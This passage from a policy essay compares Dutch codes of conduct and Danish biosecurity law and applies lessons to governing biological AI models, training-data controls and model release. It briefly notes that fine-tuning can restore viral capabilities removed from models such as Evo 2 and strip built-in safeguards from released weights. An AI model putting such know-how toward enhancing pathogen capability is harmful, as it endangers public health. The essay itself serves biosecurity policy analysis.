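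The result indicates whether the work may be dual-use, and the researcher can then discuss it with an adviser at the institution. This makes the Code's screening rule much easier to follow. However, none of the fifteen questions is about a current threat, which the Academy had made part of its definition. Researchers fill in the tool anonymously, and the Office stores none of the answers. That is good for security and probably for candour, but the Office cannot check what people answered or whether they acted on it.

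Researchers can also approach the foreign ministry before they have a paper to send, which meets part of Fouchier's complaint. They can ask for an early classification, to find out whether their information is on the control list, or make a trial request, to learn how the ministry would view a licence application. The ministry told Erasmus Magazine that it had received no licence applications for scientific publications in 2014 or 2015, although Fouchier had predicted that hundreds of papers a year would need a licence. Perhaps nearly all of those papers fell under the exemptions for basic research and public information, or perhaps their authors did not think to apply.

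There is little evidence that awareness has improved. When someone at the symposium asked whether the Office had measured its impact, Bleijs said that awareness of the Code had been quite low at first, but that more people were coming to the Office's events and the discussions were becoming more detailed. But the people who attend probably already care about the subject. Two years later, van der Bruggen still thought that life scientists had limited awareness of possible misuse.

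### The Danish alternative

Denmark chose legislation, and its parliament passed a biosecurity law in 2008. The Centre for Biosecurity and Biopreparedness has enforced it since 2009. Laboratories need a licence to work with controlled materials, and according to the US National Academies' *Examples of Activities Across the Governance Landscape* (2018), applicants must also assess whether they have any dual-use technology. The centre checks their answers during inspections, some unannounced. It also screens publications and can inspect unlicensed laboratories if their research suggests potential for misuse. Violations can lead to fines or prison.

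The Danes rely on self-assessment too, but an inspector may check it. A Danish laboratory deals with the authority before it starts working with a controlled virus, whereas Fouchier's dispute with the export officials began when he had results to publish.

John-Erik Stig Hansen, the centre's director, told the Amsterdam symposium that the system worked. Around 2004, inspectors had visited 96 laboratories and found at least one component for biological weapons research accessible in about half of them. By 2016, he said, Denmark complied fully with UN Security Council Resolution 1540. The centre had imposed fines more than once and banned one project, but nobody had gone to prison.

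Hansen was describing his own agency's success, and he gave no figures for costs and no recent inspection figures to compare with the old ones. He said that the rules did not hamper research and that Denmark still had biotech companies, but still having such companies is a low standard. Some Danish researchers had complained that the rules were too strict, and the Academy had worried in 2013 that stricter rules in the Netherlands could put Dutch scientists at a disadvantage.

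The Dutch had even less evidence that their own system worked. Hansen asked how they knew it did, since everyone will say that they comply. He suggested inspecting Dutch laboratories to see how hard it was to obtain dual-use material, and combining the results with police and intelligence reports on attempts to acquire it over the previous 10 to 15 years. This would test the Dutch approach fairly without requiring the Netherlands to adopt the Danish one.

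Other options fall between the two. France, for example, has a national advisory council on biosecurity that can make recommendations on the funding, conduct and publication of dual-use research. It resembles the committee that the Dutch government rejected, except that three of its six members come from government and the French Academy of Sciences nominates the other three.

### The rules today

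The Code remains the Dutch standard for scientists, and the Biosecurity Office still refers researchers to it. In October 2015 the health minister told Parliament that researchers in the Netherlands followed it (Ziengs and Schippers, 2015, *Aanhangsel van de Handelingen*). The Dutch Academy also helped its Indonesian counterpart produce a biosecurity code, which appeared in 2016.

The Tianjin Biosecurity Guidelines, an international text from 2021, offer principles that institutions and countries can use to write or improve their own codes. They grew out of a draft code that Tianjin University in China introduced in 2015 and that scientists and diplomats discussed at treaty meetings over the following years.

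Dutch law on biosecurity has remained limited. In 2012 the government told Parliament that, with a few exceptions, the law set no biosecurity requirements beyond those for biosafety. According to the foreign minister's summary of new EU proposals, *Nieuwe Commissievoorstellen en initiatieven van de lidstaten van de Europese Unie* (van Weel, 2026), the government was still relying largely on biosafety measures in February 2026 to help prevent deliberate release as well.

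One of these proposals, the European Biotech Act, could change that. The European Commission published the first part on 16 December 2025. It mainly aims to make European health biotechnology more competitive, but it would also set minimum biosecurity rules. Each member state would have to name at least one authority to supervise and enforce these rules, assess reports of suspicious transactions, and coordinate with other countries and EU bodies. The Netherlands would then need a biosecurity authority with enforcement powers, which the Biosecurity Office, as an information point, does not have. Reports of suspicious transactions might expose someone trying to buy dangerous material, but would not help decide whether a scientist should publish a paper like Fouchier's. In February 2026 the proposal still needed the approval of the European Parliament and a qualified majority of member states.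 The Dutch government then expected the second part, on the rest of the biotechnology sector, towards the end of the year.

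## Codes or law for AI researchers

Some AI developers must now decide, much as Fouchier did, whether to release work that could also help someone make a dangerous virus. The biosecurity specialists Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues (2025), in *Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models*, compare dual-use research to biological AI models, which learn from large amounts of data such as genetic sequences and protein structures. These models may let people replace long series of experiments with faster, cheaper work on a computer.

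They draw mostly on American experience: policies on dual-use research, reports from the National Academies and advice from the NSABB. They use it to work out which abilities developers should test a model for before releasing it. The Dutch case is more relevant to who should make the rules and settle disputes, and the older argument about codes for life scientists is more useful on that question.

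### The case for codes

Supporters of codes usually base their case on scientists' expertise. NSABB's *Codes of Conduct Tool Kit* describes scientists themselves as the most critical tool for oversight. In a Swiss consultation described in *Addressing the Misuse Potential of Life Science Research*, life scientists strongly agreed that their own community should deal with misuse, because assessing the risks takes expert knowledge. Most of them also questioned the use of national biosecurity regulations, though people rarely ask for more regulation of their own work.

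The argument from expertise is at least as strong in AI, since the people who train a model can test it before anyone else. In 2025 Pannu and colleagues found that the industry had no common approach to evaluating biological models, and that no outside group had published a biosecurity assessment of one.

Codes and guidelines are also quick to change. *Pathogen Security* gives the example of genetic engineering. Scientists met at Asilomar in California in 1975 to discuss its dangers, and a new committee of the National Institutes of Health then wrote guidelines that forbade certain experiments. The committee could update them as scientific judgement changed. According to this account, scientists avoided restrictive legislation by acting early.

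Asilomar is a weaker precedent for voluntary codes than it looks, because the resulting guidelines covered all recombinant DNA research at any institution that received US federal funds for it. The Dutch funding agencies only asked applicants to refer to the Code. An AI company funded by investors and customers has little reason to fear losing a research grant.

Codes can also be adopted across borders more easily than laws. The Dutch licence requirement applied to Fouchier but not to Kawaoka in Wisconsin. Scientists in many countries can adopt the same principles without waiting for a treaty, as the academies did in 2005. Codes can also be introduced to people while they are still students. The Royal Society, in *The roles of codes of conduct* (2005), suggested extending codes based on existing health and safety regulations, which would give institutions an opportunity to teach those regulations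 too.

### The case against relying on them

*Pathogen Security* counts the avoidance of legislation as a success, but it is one only if the legislation was unnecessary. *The bioscience revolution & the biological weapons threat* prefers government enforcement to self-regulation. It calls for safeguards that others can verify, significant sanctions for those who ignore them, and research funding that depends on compliance. Unlike doctors, AI researchers and most other scientists have no licence to practise that they could lose.

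It is also hard to write a code that is both specific and widely acceptable. When the Swiss scientists saw a compilation of existing biosecurity codes, some disliked the restrictive tone and wanted a statement of values that would help researchers reflect on their projects. Others wanted concrete rules, but conceded that these would be difficult to write for all life scientists and that individual institutions would probably have to develop them. A single code for AI researchers would have to cover chatbots as well as protein design, so it would probably be even vaguer.

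Scientists may also lack the information they need to judge the risks of their work. The danger of the mousepox paper depended largely on whether anyone outside the two official stores in the United States and Russia had smallpox virus, and governments keep detailed intelligence on that question secret. AI developers face the same problem. In October 2024, a US national security memorandum directed the Department of Defense to advance classified evaluations of whether AI models could generate or worsen biological threats, but even a conscientious developer could not read the results without a security clearance.

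Officials know more about threats than scientists do, but they may not be able to judge a project's scientific value, and their jobs incline them towards caution just as scientists' jobs incline them towards publishing. This is a good argument for something the Dutch Code lacked, a mixed panel of scientists, security experts and others to decide the hardest cases. A code could require researchers to refer such cases to the panel, and a funder or a law could enforce that duty.

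### Whether codes change conduct

There is little evidence on this, and much of it is about what researchers think of codes, which is easier to find out than whether codes change their behavior.

The Dutch universities had a general code of conduct for scientific practice from 2005, and Delft University of Technology formally adopted it. An interviewer later asked 14 researchers in Delft's biotechnology department about the code. Only two had heard of it, and none used it in their work. Eleven remarked, without prompting, that it stated the obvious, and one said that scientists who break the rules know very well that they are doing so. Yet all 14 could describe ethical dilemmas they or their colleagues had faced, such as whether to leave out weak results or how to write about a company that was paying for the research. They agreed with the code's principles but did not see how it would help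 them apply those principles.

This was a small group in one department, and the university had not yet introduced the code there. A later survey of PhD candidates about the 2018 version gives a better impression. *How do PhD candidates perceive good research practices* reports that 83% of the candidates' clarity ratings and 77% of their relevance ratings were 4 or 5. But the candidates also thought that researchers often failed to follow some of the standards, with perceived non-adherence ranging from 5% to 34% depending on the practice. They also considered several practices that the code treats as minor shortcomings to be serious misconduct.

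A code can be clear and relevant to its readers even when they see people breaking it. Neither the interviews nor the survey shows whether conduct would have been worse without a code. Finding out would require comparing the decisions, rather than the opinions, of similar groups with and without one.

### AI in the Dutch research integrity code

The successor to that code, the revised Netherlands Code of Conduct for Research Integrity, covers AI. The Academy presented it on 20 October 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. Bergshoeff (2026), in *Nieuwe gedragscode voor wetenschap benadrukt ‘eigenheid en autonomie’*, reports that it applies to researchers at universities, universities of applied sciences, academic hospitals and other research institutions.

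A new standard requires researchers to ensure that the technologies they use comply with the code's principles and standards. Van Rooij, who sat on the committee that wrote the code, writes in *Critical AI Literacy for Research Integrity* (2026) that complying will take extra attention and enough critical knowledge of AI. Researchers have to work out for themselves what the standard means in practice, although the code calls on institutions to issue clear guidelines on which technologies, including AI tools, researchers may use.

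The Academy chose broad wording deliberately. *Conceptversie NGWI 2026*, the draft it released for comment in 2025, explains that the code refers to technologies in general because the meaning of "AI" keeps changing. The draft also contained a more specific rule that researchers use only technologies whose functionality is known and scientifically validated. Delta's *New code of conduct for researchers* comments that this will be difficult with programs such as ChatGPT, because it is hard to say what sources they used or how they processed the data. A strict reading of the rule would exclude tools that many researchers use every day, a problem the broader standard avoids while giving much less guidance.

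The integrity code has more force than the Code on biosecurity. Anyone who doubts the integrity of a piece of research can complain to the university and then appeal to the national research integrity board. The draft provides for sanctions and describes the code as a form of self-regulation that binds the institutions that endorse it. If the code conflicts with a statute, the statute prevails. Companies can choose whether to endorse the code.

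Under the draft, researchers who break a law or another code in an area bordering on research integrity may also breach the integrity code and face sanctions under it. If the Academy counts biosecurity as such an area, ignoring the 2007 Code could lead to sanctions that the 2007 Code does not include.

The integrity code would still be of little help with dangerous AI research. The draft deals only with research integrity in the strict sense, that is, whether researchers use AI honestly and carefully. It leaves out knowledge security and wider ethical questions, so someone could follow every standard and still release a model that helps people design viruses.

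### Commitments and laws on biological models

More than 100 people, many of them academic developers of biological models, have signed voluntary commitments to evaluate AI systems for meaningful safety and security concerns before release and to develop evaluation methods together. Two of Pannu's co-authors are among the signatories. The commitments specify when to evaluate a model, but a promise to test it does not settle who decides whether to release it if the results are worrying and the developer still wants to go ahead. Fouchier and his critics faced the same problem after everyone had read the manuscript.

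Governments have tried firmer measures than voluntary codes. In October 2023 a US executive order required developers to report models trained mainly on biological sequences if the training used more than 10²³ computing operations. Some genomic models have since passed that threshold. The next administration revoked the order in January 2025, after fifteen months, whereas the voluntary Dutch Code has lasted since 2007.

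The EU's AI Act is a statute, so it is harder to undo than a voluntary code. The EU set up an AI Office in 2024 to monitor and enforce it. The Act governs general-purpose models that pose systemic risk, but it excludes models used only for scientific research. Many developers of biological models are academics, so their work may fall outside the law. Voluntary commitments and the rules of institutions and funders therefore matter more for them than for a large AI company.

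Any rule, voluntary or not, must also specify which models or abilities are of concern. Pannu and colleagues argue that developers should test AI models for capabilities, starting with those that could help create a pathogen that causes a pandemic, rather than for knowledge of particular pathogens on a list. Lists go out of date, they argue, and may give people a false sense of security. They accept that lists are easy to follow and still useful for controlling access to whole organisms, including through export controls.

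The Dutch Academy's alternative to lists was to ask whether there was an identifiable threat. Pannu and colleagues cite a National Academies panel that considered it futile to predict exactly how terrorists or hostile states would misuse biology. Testing for capabilities is more practical because developers can do it themselves.

### Controls on the training data

*Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) proposes restricting some of the data that models learn from. An international group of more than 100 researchers had endorsed data controls at a conference for the fiftieth anniversary of Asilomar.

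Some experiments support the idea. The developers of ESM3, which generates proteins, and Evo 2, which works with genomes, left certain viral data out of training, and both models then did worse on tasks involving viruses. Some of Bloomfield's co-authors later trained Evo 2 further on sequences from viruses that infect humans. This improved its predictions of viral sequences it had not seen and of which variants of the COVID-19 virus would escape immunity. Leaving data out therefore reduces what a model can do, but anyone who has the model and the data can reverse much of the effect.

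The proposal sorts data into five Biosecurity Data Levels, according to what a model could learn from them:

| Level | What a model could learn | Example of the data |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing of special concern | The vast majority of biological data |
| 1 | General patterns in viruses that infect animals, plants and other organisms whose cells have a nucleus | Viral genome sequences |
| 2 | How viruses that could cause animal pandemics cross between species, survive in the environment or escape detection | Measurements of how well a virus binds to the tissues of different species |
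| 3 | What makes viruses that are likely to infect humans spread, cause disease, evade immunity or resist treatment | Transmission rates in animals, linked to viral variants |
| 4 | What makes potential pandemic viruses more dangerous than known natural strains | Sequences of variants shown to spread more easily |

Level 0 would carry no restrictions, and each higher level would have stricter controls. Fouchier's results would probably have belonged at level 4, since they linked changes in a flu virus to airborne spread. But the proposal applies to newly created data, so it would not affect a paper that has been public since 2012.

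For especially sensitive data, Bloomfield and colleagues recommend trusted research environments. These work as follows:

1. The organisation that runs the environment checks who the researchers are and what they want to do.
2. Approved researchers send their code to a secure computer system that holds the data, and never receive a copy.
3. The system monitors what they do.
4. Only results that have passed a risk check may leave. Researchers may not take away the raw weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, if the model learned from highly hazardous data.

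Health researchers in Britain and the United States already use such systems for patient records, though not for very large AI training runs. These systems improve on Enemark's permit for targeted export because approved researchers never hold a copy they could pass on. As with that permit, someone must still decide whom to admit.

The scheme assumes that models need data on what viruses do, and not only their genetic sequences, to acquire the most worrying abilities. Bloomfield and colleagues expect this to hold but say it needs more testing. Several models already use sequences alone to predict how well viruses will replicate and survive. If that approach works broadly, much more data would need protection, which would hinder ordinary research more. Bloomfield and colleagues would also lift the restrictions for any pathogen causing a significant outbreak, because sharing data quickly can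 save lives. That is sensible in an emergency, but nobody could take the data back afterwards.

### From viruses to models

The export officials who dealt with Fouchier could start from a named virus on a list. Regulators of general-purpose AI models have no equally obvious starting point, because a model may be able to help with many organisms, or with none until someone connects it to specialised tools. The American threshold for computing power was an attempt to provide one. Like a pathogen list, it was easy to check but only loosely related to the danger, since a model's abilities also depend on its data. Bloomfield and colleagues want experts to translate their data levels into objective classifications, which would be easier to apply but would need constant revision.

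Releasing a model can also be riskier than publishing a paper. Readers of Fouchier's paper still needed the skill and equipment to repeat the experiment. People who download a model's weights can remove a built-in safeguard by training the model further, as the Evo 2 experiment showed. Developers can instead keep the weights and let people use the model only through the developers' own servers, where they can refuse requests, watch for misuse and withdraw access. A journal can do none of this once it has printed a paper. AI developers therefore have more choices than the editors of *Science* had, and less excuse for treating the decision as one between openness and secrecy.

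AI researchers face different incentives too. Fouchier worked at a public medical centre with public money, whereas staff at an AI company answer to an employer that may lose customers to a competitor if it delays a release. A code addressed to individual researchers would put the burden on people who often cannot decide to delay one. The Dutch Code did address companies as well, but its rule on publication, like the export licence, would not affect a company that used a powerful model internally and published nothing about it.

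The Code also covers only misuse by people. Many concerns about AI involve systems that fail or act in ways their developers did not intend. These are closer to biosafety, which the Netherlands regulates by law. For such failures, the genetic modification permit is a better Dutch comparison than the Code. The two kinds of risk can also occur together. Pannu and colleagues describe AI agents that plan and carry out laboratory work, some of them intended to remove humans from the process entirely. Such an agent could do harm because someone gave it a malicious task or because it carried out a legitimate one badly.
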